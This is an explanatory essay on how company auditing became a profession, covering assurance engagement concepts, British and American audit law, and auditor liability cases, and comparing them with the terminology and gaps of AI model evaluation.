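# How auditing became a profession with fixed terms and standards, and what AI evaluation can learn from it

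## What is an audit, and how does it differ from an evaluation?

An audit is an examination of something against stated rules, which ends in a written result that other people can rely on. The best-known kind is the financial audit, in which an accountant from outside a company examines its yearly accounts and reports whether they give a fair picture of its finances. Company auditing began as a loose practice and over about 150 years acquired defined terms, licensed practitioners, legal liability, written standards and inspectors. People who examine artificial intelligence (AI) systems from outside also use the word "audit", along with "assessment" and "evaluation", but there is no agreed distinction between the three.

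Accountants classify the financial audit as one kind of assurance engagement, in which an independent practitioner examines something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion for others to rely on. Practitioners can also give assurance on non-financial subjects, such as a factory's capacity or a company's compliance with a law, so the scheme could in principle cover an AI system.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

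The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants, gives the standard list of an engagement's parts in the framework that accompanies its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The first of the list's five entries is a relationship between three parties, so an engagement needs seven things: a responsible party, a practitioner, intended users, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written conclusion.

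For example, a European manufacturer listed in New York might state in its accounts that it held $2.4 million in cash on 31 December. Management is the responsible party because it answers for the money. The audit firm is the practitioner. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to use the report, here the shareholders and a bank considering a loan. Management may also read the report, but under the IAASB's framework it cannot be the only intended user. Work that an expert does only for the client's benefit is normally consulting, however careful the expert is.

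The subject matter is the money itself. The IAASB distinguishes it from the "subject matter information", which is the figure of $2.4 million that somebody reached by measuring the money against the criteria. In an ordinary audit, the company measures the money and the auditor looks for errors in the result. The distinction matters more when the subject matter is an AI model than when it is a bank balance.

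Criteria are the benchmarks used for measurement. Under IFRS's *IAS 7 Statement of Cash Flows* (2026), part of the international accounting rules, cash comprises cash on hand and demand deposits, and "cash equivalents" are short-term investments that the holder can readily turn into a known amount of money. Suppose that $300,000 of the manufacturer's $2.4 million is in another company's shares. The manufacturer could sell them tomorrow, but nobody knows today for how much, so they are neither cash nor a cash equivalent, and the figure is wrong even though every asset behind it exists. The IFRS committee that interprets the rules considered a harder case, in which a company had promised a third party to spend a demand deposit only on certain purposes. The committee noted that IAS 7 has no test for cash beyond its definition and that the rules already allow for cash with restrictions on it,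 so such a promise does not by itself stop the deposit from being cash.

The IAASB also requires criteria to be suitable, which means relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague expectations do not qualify. Users must also be able to see the criteria, or they cannot tell what the figure means.

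The auditor then gathers evidence. The company's own ledger is weak evidence, since the people who keep it may have an interest in the figure. The PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, covers this step in its standard *AS 2310* (2023). Under the standard, the auditor sends a request directly to the bank and the bank replies directly to the auditor, so that nobody at the company can alter either message. If the reply goes to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to send it again. The auditor can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, which may give better evidence than asking the bank to agree with a printed figure, though fewer recipients may answer. The auditor can also look up the balance in the bank's own records instead of sending a request.

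If the bank's number differs from the company's by $40, the auditor can let it pass, because only material errors count. An error is material if users of the financial statements might reasonably decide differently because of it. The $300,000 in shares is an eighth of the stated balance, which would probably matter to a lender.

Last, the practitioner writes a conclusion. In a full audit, this is a positive opinion that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position. It conveys reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. A lighter engagement conveys limited assurance in weaker words. The opinion on the cash applies only to 31 December, though a real auditor gives one opinion on the accounts as a whole, of which cash is one item among many. When the subject is a process, the practitioner ordinarily concludes only on the period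 of the engagement, not on whether the process will keep working.

### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

Makers and buyers of goods have a separate vocabulary for similar work, and writers on AI borrow from it too. Its reference text is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint publication of two international standards organisations. The provider of a thing carries out a first-party examination. Someone with an interest in using the thing, such as a buyer, carries out a second-party examination. A third-party examiner is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. The label depends on control and interest, so a consultant who runs a company's internal audit on its behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. *Conformity assessment* also lists regulators who enforce product laws as second parties, because they represent users.

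*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a standard for water pipes that sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and a method for checking it. In testing, a laboratory puts a sample under pressure and records what happens. In an inspection, an inspector looks over the plumbing in a new building and judges whether the installers fitted the pipes correctly, which relies more on professional judgement than testing does.

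An attestation is a statement that the pipe, as a product, has met the requirements. Neither the laboratory nor the inspector makes this statement. It is called a declaration if the manufacturer issues it and a certification if an independent body does. A certifier can use the laboratory's report as evidence, and it may keep taking samples from the market afterwards, since the certificate also covers pipes that nobody has tested. In accreditation, an accreditation body examines the laboratory or the certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. A laboratory's accreditation does not show that the pipes it tests are good.

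### What an evaluation of an AI model is

An evaluation of an AI model has a set of tasks, a way of drawing out the model's ability, a score, and an inference from the score. The tasks are often a benchmark, which here means a fixed set of questions that evaluators put to many models to compare them. Other evaluations give the model a longer task, such as finding a flaw in software.

Evaluators call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". It covers the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets, and it can change the result a great deal. For instance, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model might score close to zero on a test of knowledge about weapons while knowing most of the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies. Partly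 because refusals can hide what a model knows, it lists a version of the model with minimal safeguards among the kinds of access a developer may give an auditor.

Scoring is increasingly automatic. Another language model often does the grading, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). Automatic scoring appeals to evaluators because of its scale and its consistency when comparing models.

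Most of the difficulty lies in the inference from the test result to the claim. Suppose a model answers 61 of 100 questions correctly. If those questions were drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones, statistics alone would let us estimate the model's accuracy on the whole pool at between about 51% and 71%. But a claim that the model "is good at mathematical reasoning" or "cannot help someone build a weapon" also depends on whether the questions measure the ability it names, and NIST warns that they often do not. Carnahan and Phelps give an example of the same mistake in household goods. A standard that covers only the cord of a coffee pot cannot support a claim that the pot is electrically safe, because the standard does not cover the heating element.

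The list of parts used for the cash balance can also be applied to a real evaluation. In a study of how to analyse benchmark scores, NIST researchers evaluated 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks. They reached the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model. They estimated "generalized accuracy", roughly the accuracy to expect on the wider pool of questions that a benchmark represents.

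| Part | In the NIST study | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The developers of the 22 models, though the researchers did the measuring and had no developer's figure to check | Partly |
| Practitioner | The NIST researchers | Yes |
| Intended users | Other evaluators who want better statistics; nobody with a particular decision to make about a model | Partly |
| Subject matter | The models' performance on the questions | Yes |
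| Criteria | A rule for marking answers right or wrong, but none for what score would be good enough | Partly |
| Evidence | The models' answers | Yes |
| Written conclusion | Estimates with their uncertainty, but no opinion on whether a model meets a requirement | No |

These gaps are reasonable in this study, whose purpose was statistical method, but many evaluations with more practical aims have them too. Evaluations nearly always have tasks, answers and scores, but they often lack a stated requirement, a named set of users or a conclusion that the evaluator takes responsibility for. When a developer tests its own model against a danger limit in its own safety policy, the criteria are firmer, but the practitioner is no longer independent.

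Even the marking rule falls somewhat short of the IAASB's test of reliability, under which different practitioners should get reasonably consistent results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

In accounting terms, an evaluation mostly produces subject matter information, as counting the money does. A score that a developer publishes for its own model is like the manufacturer's $2.4 million, a figure that an outsider could then check. When an outsider runs the evaluation, the nearest equivalent is what the IAASB calls a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring. The practitioner must also obtain assurance that the measurement is free from material error, and say so in a conclusion. An outsider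 who agrees a list of tests with the developer, runs them and reports the scores has done something closer to an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement. Accountants do plenty of that work but do not count it as assurance, because the report contains findings and no conclusion.

Better documentation may not be enough to supply the missing parts. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, warns that evaluators cannot examine some characteristics of AI systems with the rigour that a high-assurance engagement needs. Many findings will be probabilities, and they will go out of date quickly as systems and their surroundings change.

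### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

Brundage and colleagues offer the most deliberate attempt so far to fix the words for AI. Verification, for them, is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. Assessment is the broad word, for work that involves evaluation, verification or both. (Their glossary makes it broader still, so that it takes in any effort to determine the properties of a system or a company, even an informal one.)

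An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to provide assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it, or both. This purpose distinguishes an audit from other assessments, since a benchmark score can be excellent evaluation without providing assurance. The general definition requires the party to be qualified but not independent. Brundage and colleagues reserve the narrower term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party audits, with deep and secure access to non-public information, of developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They separately propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence such an audit deserves.

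Other bodies define these terms differently. NIST makes evaluation the umbrella term, with verification and validation as types of it and testing as one method among many. It also requires the evaluator to compare the thing being evaluated with a documented set of criteria or characteristics, whereas Brundage and colleagues count any measurement as an evaluation. ISO/IEC uses "verification" for checking a claim about what has already happened and "validation" for checking a claim about future use, such as a developer's statement that its model will be safe in hospitals. It treats an audit as a way of gathering and weighing information, and any attestation as a later step. It also notes that people who work in accreditation call their audits "assessments", a narrower use of a word that serves as the broad term in another vocabulary.

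It can also be unclear whether an assessor is a second or third party. Brundage and colleagues count pre-release model testing by the British and American government AI institutes as third-party assessment. Under a strict reading of ISO/IEC, a government body that acts for the public might be a second party.

Suppose a laboratory compares a model with a published safety standard, finds that it meets most of the requirements, and sends its findings only to the developer. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the laboratory has carried out an audit. NIST would call the work an evaluation, and also verification if the developer had built the model to that standard. Brundage and colleagues would call it an assessment in any case, but an audit only if the laboratory set out to provide assurance. An accountant's answer would depend on who besides the developer was going to read the report.

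## How did company auditing become a profession?

The office of auditor is centuries older than the profession. Pixley (1901), in *Auditors*, a manual for accountants and lawyers, found mention of an auditor of the City of London's accounts in 1299. In 1599 the auditors of Dublin reported that two citizens owed the city a little over £128, and the city ordered them jailed unless they paid or handed over silver as security. These auditors had considerable power but did not need a qualification, and neither did the first company auditors.

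### The British Companies Acts

A joint stock company raises money from many shareholders, most of whom take no part in running it. Until 1844, founders who wanted a British company to be legally separate from its owners generally needed a royal charter or their own Act of Parliament. The Joint Stock Companies Act of that year let them register the company instead if it met certain conditions, one of which was appointing an auditor (Murphy, 1980, *Some aspects of auditing evolution in Canada*). The Act did not require auditors to have any training, and companies often chose one of their own shareholders.

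A year later Parliament made shareholder auditors the default for companies that still had their own Acts, such as railways. Under the *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act 1845*, shareholders elected two auditors unless the company's own Act provided otherwise. Each auditor had to own at least one share, and could not hold office in the company or have any other interest in it. The directors sent them the accounts 14 days before the shareholders' meeting, and the auditors could either write a special report or "simply confirm" the figures. These auditors were fairly independent of the directors, but nothing ensured that they understood accounts. The Act let them employ accountants at the company's expense, so a trained accountant could work on an audit as the auditor's assistant.

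In 1856 Parliament repealed the 1844 Act and dropped the duty to have an audit. A schedule to the new Act, reprinted in the Irish Statute Book, set out model rules for any company that did not register its own. The model rules included an audit, but founders who did not want one could leave it out by registering different rules. Auditors "need not be Shareholders" under the model rules. They could see the books and question the directors, and they had to state whether the balance sheet was "full and fair" and gave a "true and correct view" of the company's affairs. If the shareholders failed to elect an auditor, a fifth of them could ask the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, to appoint one.

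Murphy, following two earlier historians, explains the British audit rules as a condition of limited liability, which caps what shareholders can lose if their company fails. The dates only partly support this. Companies under the 1844 Act did not have limited liability until 1855, and the 1856 Act offered limited liability while making the audit optional.

The bargain of limited liability in return for an audit is clearer in banking. The City of Glasgow Bank failed in October 1878, after its directors had published false balance sheets. Its shareholders had unlimited liability, so they had to pay its debts, which ruined many of them. The Companies Act 1879 let other banks limit their shareholders' liability. It also introduced what Chest of Books' *Recent Banking Legislation Part 3* calls a "compulsory and independent audit" at least once a year. The shareholders appointed the auditors, who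 had to sign the balance sheet. The duty covered only banks that registered as limited companies after the Act, so a bank that kept its old form could still go without an audit.

Parliament extended the compulsory audit to companies generally in 1900, and Pixley published a new edition of his manual partly for that reason. The law did not require auditors to have any training until the Companies Acts of 1947 and 1948, a century after Parliament first told companies to appoint auditors. Under these Acts, most auditors had to belong to an accountants' body that the Board of Trade recognised. There were exceptions for some private companies, and for people whom the Board accepted for their experience or foreign qualifications.

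### Charters, examinations and titles

Accountants formed professional bodies during the decades when most British companies could choose whether to have an audit. The Society of Accountants in Edinburgh received a royal charter in 1854, which made it a legal body with official standing, and accountants in Glasgow followed in 1855. Much of the Edinburgh accountants' business came from the courts, so their petition for a charter stressed their knowledge of insolvency, property and the law of Scotland. Auditing was not yet the main work of either group. In England, five local and national societies combined to form the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, which received its charter in 1880.

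The chartered bodies controlled entry by apprenticeship and examination. A trainee was "articled", or bound by contract, to an established firm for several years. Pixley, a fellow of the English institute, published the first edition of his manual, written mainly for students, about a year after the institute received its charter. By 1901 he had arranged the book around the institute's intermediate and final examinations. In the book he argued that auditors should have training, and that it was a fallacy to insist that they own shares in the companies they audited.

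The chartered bodies also excluded many working accountants. In 1885 some of them founded a rival, the Society of Accountants and Auditors, which set its own examinations. In Scotland the chartered societies sued another new body, and in 1893 the court barred its members from putting "C.A." after their names.

American accountants got their title from state legislatures. New York passed the first such law in 1896, creating the title "certified public accountant", or CPA. According to Previts's *American Accountancy, An Overview, 1900-1925*, New York candidates took a four-part examination in accounting theory, commercial law, auditing and practical problems, although the state waived it for some. They also needed five years' experience, good character and a high school education, at a time when the median American had about eight years of schooling. There were fewer than 250 CPAs in the country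 in 1900. By 1920 the states had issued more than 5,000 certificates, and every state except New Mexico had a CPA law.

New York's law let only certificate holders use the letters CPA, but anyone could still call himself an accountant, examine a company's books and sign a report on them. The title was useful because clients could not easily judge an accountant's skill. Previts notes that there was otherwise no way to tell which of the many people calling themselves accountants were competent. But companies did not have to buy audits, or to use a CPA if they did, and a certificate could not show that its holder had done a particular audit well.

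The British rule of the 1940s barred companies within its scope from appointing unqualified auditors. Many people who could not call themselves "chartered" could still audit these companies, because the Board of Trade recognised several bodies, including the society that the outsiders had founded in 1885.

### American audits before 1934

No general law required companies in the United States to have audits until the 1930s, so earlier records show what companies did when they had a choice. For *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) searched scanned annual reports up to 1940 from two archives for auditors' statements. Their sample has 1,528 publicly traded companies and 124 auditors. The ten largest auditors signed 68% of the statements.

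Fewer than 30% of the companies had an audit in 1900, and about 80% had one in 1933. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then created a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which required audits of companies listed on the stock exchanges. The audit rate after 1934 was 15.6 percentage points above its earlier average of 71.5%, but most of that difference came from a rise that had begun decades earlier. After adjusting for this trend, Bourveau and colleagues found an increase of 4.3 to 6 points. They also compared companies newly required to have audits with companies that were exempt or had already been required to have them. These comparisons gave increases of 3.4 to 7.9 points, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

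The 80% figure partly reflects stock exchange pressure rather than free choice. From April 1932 the New York Stock Exchange asked companies that wanted a listing to commit to yearly audits, and 56% of the sample traded there. But this was a private rule, and it came too late to explain most of the rise since 1900.

The auditors' statements changed more than the audit rate did. They became about 50% longer, while the time between the end of a company's financial year and the auditor's signature grew by 8% at most, which suggests that auditors were writing more without doing much more work. Auditors had often vouched for a company's financial position, but later they gave an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted accounting principles. One company's auditor made this change between 1932 and 1935. Bourveau and colleagues think the change may have given investors less assurance.

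The SEC does not seem to have caused these changes. The exchange and the American Institute of Accountants, a professional body, proposed a standard form of statement in January 1934, months before Congress passed the Act. Statements had already been growing more alike for several years. They also changed in much the same way at companies whose shares traded "over the counter", outside the exchanges, where the mandate did not apply.

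Investors do not seem to have gained much from the mandate either. Companies that it forced to have audits saw no significant improvement in market value, or in how easily investors could trade their shares, compared with companies that already had audits. This comparison would miss a benefit that reached both groups, such as greater trust in audited accounts generally. Bourveau and colleagues consider that unlikely, partly because over-the-counter companies followed similar trends. Their result also concerns a mandate almost on its own, since the SEC at first left auditing standards and the supervision of auditors to the profession, so we can learn little from it about what standards and inspection add.

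The published version of the study, *Public company auditing around the securities exchange act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2025), concludes that early regulation was "seemingly limited to codifying existing practices". Its sample is slightly different. ESSEC Knowledge's *What the ESG field can learn from the evolution of public company* reports that it covers 1,517 companies and more than 16,000 reports, and that the audit rate rose from 25% in 1900 to almost 90% in 1940.

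### Investors' demand and competition for work

One explanation for the profession is investor demand. Managers control shareholders' money, and shareholders who expect managers to waste or take it will pay less for shares. Managers therefore gain from hiring someone credible to check their accounts. An auditor with many clients has a reason to resist pressure from any one of them, since a scandal could drive away the rest. Economists such as Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman made this case in the 1980s, and traced the practice back to the English merchant guilds to show that audits did not depend on regulation.

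In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that professions compete for "jurisdiction", meaning recognised control over a kind of task. When new technology or new kinds of organisation create tasks that nobody controls, or weaken the group that controls existing ones, other groups claim those tasks in the workplace, before the public and in law. Abstract knowledge helps them, because a group that can explain why its methods work can apply them to new problems and dismiss its rivals as mere technicians. One group may win full control, the groups may divide the work, or one may work under another.

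Demand explains the spread of American audits well. Audits became common without a general legal requirement, and the companies that bought them were those with the most to gain. Before 1934, companies that never had audits were larger, more profitable and more likely to pay dividends than the rest, so they probably needed new investors less. Companies also tended to choose auditors who had many clients, did not depend heavily on any one of them, worked nearby and knew the industry. These preferences were, if anything, stronger before 1934 than after. The preference for auditors with many clients is partly built into the data, as Bourveau and colleagues acknowledge, because an auditor has many clients only if many companies choose it.

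Abbott's theory explains little about why anyone wanted a company's accounts checked, but it helps explain who did the checking. British shareholders already wanted audits in 1845, but the law gave the job to other shareholders, with accountants as optional help. Over the next century, accountants went from assistants to the only people most companies could lawfully appoint as auditors. They were doing the work well before they had a legal monopoly on it, and in between they acquired titles, examinations and a literature. Pixley's attack on the share qualification fits Abbott's theory, since it replaces one test of fitness, a stake in the company, with another that Pixley's own institute could supply. American accountants developed their abstract knowledge in the universities. According to Previts, no American college offered accounting as a major subject in 1900, but more than 40 did by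 1920.

The British case still does not fully fit Abbott's theory, which is mainly about professions competing with each other. In company auditing, the accountants' main rivals were amateur shareholders, who had no organisation to defend them. Accountants did compete with lawyers, but over insolvency work more than audits. The court case over "C.A." was a dispute among accountants about a name.

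Governments had their own reasons for wanting audits, which are not central to either explanation. Canada made company audits compulsory in 1917, just after introducing taxes on profits and incomes that its finance ministry lacked the staff to administer. Murphy thinks the taxes were probably the main reason for the audit rule, because audited accounts saved the government some checking. He also suspects that accountants had lobbied for the compulsory audit that the province of Ontario introduced in 1907. Ontario's accounting institute had proposed other parts of the same law, but the evidence that accountants lobbied for the audit is circumstantial.

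There is better evidence of lobbying in Washington. In 1917 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission proposed a national register of public accountants, but it was never created. When Congress took up securities regulation in the 1930s, its rule-makers considered having federal officials do the audits, or at least having the federal government license auditors. Leading auditors argued that they already had the expertise and independence for the job and that a federal auditor would be costly and inefficient, and they won. Investors would have wanted audited accounts either way, but if the auditors had lost, civil servants might have done much of the work.

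## When must an auditor pay for a wrong report?

To make an auditor pay for a wrong report, whoever lost money must usually show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, failed in it and caused the loss. An error in the report is not enough by itself. English judges settled the basic content of the duty in the 1890s, but courts and legislators still disagree about to whom auditors owe it.

### Reasonable care

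The Victorian Companies Acts required auditors to report whether a balance sheet was "full and fair", but did not specify how much checking to do first. According to Chandler (1996), in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*, accountants disagreed about this in 1892, partly because courts had decided so few cases about auditors. The English Court of Appeal soon answered the question in two judgments, which Levy (1954) reprints in *Accountants' Legal Responsibility* along with the main American cases.

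The first judgment, *London and General Bank* (1895), concerned a bank that had to be audited under the 1879 Act. Much of its money was on loan to companies connected with its chairman, which were supporting each other financially. In February 1892 the auditor, Theobald, told the directors in detail how bad the loans were and advised against paying a dividend. The shareholders saw only a balance sheet that listed £346,975 of loans and securities at full value, with a remark that the value of the assets was "dependent upon realisation". The chairman had promised to mention Theobald's report at the meeting, and did so without drawing attention to it. The shareholders voted themselves a 7% dividend out of profits that existed only in the accounts.

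Lord Justice Lindley held that an auditor must find out and state the company's true financial position, not merely confirm that the balance sheet agrees with the books. The auditor must use reasonable care and skill but "is not an insurer". If nothing looks suspicious, checking a few items at random can be enough. Theobald had investigated well enough, but he was at fault for giving the shareholders only a hint when he owed them information. The court held him liable, together with the directors, for the £8,486 dividend. It did not hold him liable for the previous year's £5,946 dividend, because nobody had proved that he knew, or should have known, that the books were misleading at that time.

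In *Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896), a manager had overstated the mill's stock of cotton and yarn for four years running. The auditors copied his totals into the balance sheet and marked them "as per manager's certificate". They would have exposed the fraud if they had compared his totals with the mill's other books, which recorded how much cotton it had bought and how much yarn it had sold. The trial judge ordered the auditors to repay the dividends, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision. It reasoned that the manager had an excellent reputation, nothing had aroused suspicion, and counting stock was not an auditor's job. Lord Justice Lopes said that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and noted that auditors' pay was moderate.

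*The Duties of Auditors*, published in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald that July, reported a leading London newspaper's complaint that the ruling reduced auditors to counting machines. The Herald itself defended the court, arguing that an accountant cannot be an expert on the value of every kind of stock. That defence is weak on these facts, because the comparison required arithmetic and the company's own books more than knowledge of cotton.

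### Lenders the auditor has never met

Both English claims were made on behalf of the company that had hired the auditors, but in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) the claim came from an outside lender. Fred Stern & Co. imported rubber into New York with borrowed money. Its auditors, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of $1.07 million, and supplied 32 signed copies. They knew that Stern would show the copies to lenders and others, but not which ones. Stern was in fact insolvent. One of its employees had added $706,843 of invented customer debts beneath a total that a junior auditor had just worked out, and the auditors apparently never looked at the 17 false invoices behind the figure. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money relying on the certificate and lost it when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence.

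New York's highest court agreed that the jury could find the audit careless but threw out the award. If carelessness were enough, Chief Judge Cardozo wrote, one slip could create liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Lawyers who vouch for bonds would face the same risk. He thought only a legislature should make so large a change.

Cardozo had to explain why his own decision in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922) did not apply. In that case, a seller of beans hired public weighers, who overstated the weight of 905 bags by 11,854 pounds. The buyer had no contract with the weighers but recovered from them the $1,261 it had overpaid. The weighers had sent the buyer a copy of the certificate and knew it would pay by the stated weight, so informing the buyer was the "end and aim of the transaction". Stern's auditors, by contrast, worked mainly for Stern's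 benefit.

The rule for fraud was different, because an auditor owes honesty to everyone the client can be expected to show the report to. Cardozo also counted it as fraud for an auditor to claim knowledge he does not have. Touche, Niven had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books, and a jury could find that the firm had never checked, so he ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. An auditor may therefore still have to pay for extreme carelessness, because a jury may treat it as evidence that the auditor did not really believe the report.

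Under this rule, an auditor's liability could depend on the exact words of the certificate. In *Beardsley v. Ernst*, an Ohio case of 1934, auditors had certified yearly income of more than $20 million for a match company that had actually earned about $8 million. An investor sued for fraud and lost, because the certificate disclosed that some of the figures came from statements sent from abroad.

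### Section 11 of the Securities Act

Congress made the change that Cardozo had declined to make, but only for some investors. The Securities Act of 1933 generally requires a company that offers new securities to the public to file a registration statement, which includes audited accounts. Section 11 of the Act, now the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets anyone who acquires those securities sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They can sue the company, its directors, the underwriters and any accountant who agreed to be named as having certified part of the statement.

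The buyer needs no contract with the accountant and does not have to prove carelessness. The accountant avoids liability by proving that he investigated reasonably and then had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the part he certified was true and complete. So if the evidence about the quality of an audit is evenly balanced, a buyer who sues under section 11 wins, while a client who sues for negligence loses. Most buyers also do not have to show that they relied on the statement. Those who bought after the company had published a further twelve months of earnings must, but even they need not have read it.

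Suppose a company sells new shares at $20 and they are worth $8 when a buyer sues. The buyer can claim $12 a share. If the accountant proves that something else, such as a general slump, caused $5 of the fall, the claim drops to $7. Someone who later paid $26 for one of the same shares cannot claim for the extra $6, because the calculation counts the purchase price only up to the original offering price.

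In *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, Wiesen (1978) examined the record to find what Congress intended when it chose private auditors over federal ones. The key witness was Colonel Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants. He told senators that 85% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits, and argued that government involvement would make the public rely too heavily on the figures. He answered "our conscience" when a senator asked him who audited the auditors.

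Wiesen found little sign of the thorough inquiry that the SEC later described. The senators did not explore how government audits would work. Carter had to give them the 85% figure twice, and one senator wondered whether a company's own controller was much the same as an auditor. The chairman wanted to "get through with this". In later decades, some people cited the decision as evidence that Congress saw auditors as an arm of government, and others as evidence that it wanted to protect the confidence between auditor and client. Congress made the decision so casually that it is poor evidence for either view.

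Congress's intentions on liability are clearer. Wiesen quotes William O. Douglas, whom he credits as one of the Act's drafters. Douglas wrote in 1933 that the Act protected buyers of securities as fully as Ultramares had asked the court to protect a creditor.

### Wider and narrower duties after 1964

British judges had also been reluctant to allow claims for careless words outside a contract. The House of Lords, then the highest court, changed this in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had lost money after a bank gave a favourable reference for one of the agency's customers. The bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". But the judges held that someone who voluntarily takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to the person who relies on it.

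This left open whether auditors are responsible to everyone who invests in reliance on published accounts. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity and then took it over. Fidelity's accounts had shown a profit of £1.3 million when it had actually lost over £400,000. The Court of Appeal would have let Caparo recover its losses as an existing shareholder, but not as a potential investor (*Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*, 1989). The House of Lords rejected both claims (*Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman*, 1990).

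Under the test in *Caparo*, a duty of care exists only if the harm was foreseeable, the two parties had a sufficiently close relationship, and it is fair, just and reasonable to impose liability. Anyone could foresee that investors would read Fidelity's accounts, but the auditors did not have a close enough relationship with Caparo because they did not know of it or its plans. The Lords held that the audit required by law exists to help shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help individuals pick investments.

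An auditor can still owe a duty to an outsider if the auditor knows what the outsider will use the accounts for. In *Galoo Ltd v Bright Grahame Murray*, a claim begun in 1992, auditors had to deliver accounts to the buyer of a company so that the parties could complete the sale. According to the legal database Casemine, the buyer could pursue its claim over that purchase because the auditors knew it would use the accounts for this deal. The audited companies could not recover their trading losses, because the court held that a bad audit had allowed them to go on trading but had not caused the losses.

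*Caparo* also failed to protect the audit firm in *ADT v BDO Binder Hamlyn*, which the High Court decided in 1995 (Huntley and Mirchandani, *Liability of auditors*, 1996). An audit partner had told a bidder at a meeting that he stood by the accounts, and the firm had to pay. In Scotland, the Royal Bank of Scotland's claim against the auditors Bannerman produced a wider rule for lenders. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Auditor's liability to bank* explains that it was enough for the auditors to know the bank might rely on the accounts, even if they never intended it to. British audit reports now commonly contain a paragraph that denies responsibility to anyone but the company and its members as a body.

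American courts began to move away from *Ultramares* in 1968, when a federal court in Rhode Island challenged it in *Rusch Factors v. Levin*. *Assessing the Liability Risks of Review Engagements* (Donohue, 2011) traces how the trend spread to work short of an audit, and to clients who sued despite disclaimers, as in *1136 Tenants' Corp.* (1972). Under a common version of the wider rule, an auditor owes care to a limited group it knows will use the report for a particular kind of transaction, even without knowing their names. Other states, including New York, stayed closer to *Ultramares*.

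### Following the profession's rules

If an auditor's duty is reasonable care, doing what other auditors do is only a limited defence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit limited it in *United States of America v. Carl J. Simon* (1969), a criminal case in which prosecutors had to prove that three accountants knew a financial statement was false.

Harold Roth, the president of Continental Vending Machine Corporation, had been using its money to finance his share dealings. Continental lent the money to Valley, an affiliated company, and Valley lent it to Roth. By late 1962 Valley owed Continental about $3.5 million and could not repay, because Roth could not repay Valley. Roth and his family put up securities as collateral. The auditors then approved a footnote that described the debt as secured by "certain marketable securities". It did not mention Roth's borrowing, or that about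 80% of the securities were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose their value just when Continental got into trouble. The collateral was worth at most $2.98 million on 15 February 1963 and $395,000 ten days later.

Eight eminent accountants testified for the defence that professional standards did not require the missing disclosures. The trial judge told the jury that compliance with standards could be "very persuasive" evidence of good faith but was "not necessarily conclusive". The jury convicted all three men, and the judge fined them between $5,000 and $7,000 each. The appeal court upheld the convictions. The experts had mostly relied on their own view of what honest judgement required and could not cite specific rules that settled the matter. Accounting principles are also meant for the usual case, in which the auditor has no reason to think that the managers are dishonest,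 whereas these auditors knew that the president was draining the company.

Standards play a similar part in civil claims, although *Simon* does not decide what a merely careless auditor owes. Following them is evidence of proper work but does not guarantee that the auditor will avoid liability. Donohue calls detailed standards a "double-edged sword". They protect an accountant who has followed and documented every step, but give the other side a list of any steps the accountant missed.

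### One careless opinion, four claimants

Suppose an honest but careless auditor misses $5 million of invented sales and gives a clean opinion on the accounts. The client pays a dividend it cannot afford. A bank that the client had named to the auditor makes a loan. One investor buys new shares in an American offering whose registration statement includes the opinion, and another later buys shares on the stock exchange. The table shows who could recover for negligence under each judge-made rule, and who could sue under section 11.

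| Who relied on the opinion | *Ultramares* | Wider American rule | *Caparo* | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it issued the shares |
| The named bank | Only if the report was mainly for the bank's use | Yes, if the auditor knew what the loan was for | Yes, if the auditor knew and intended that it would rely on the report for this loan | No, it bought no securities |
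| The buyer of new shares | No | Only as one of a limited group that the auditor expected to rely on it | No, if the opinion was only the yearly audit | Yes |
| The later market buyer | No | Usually not | No | Only if the shares came from the registered offering |

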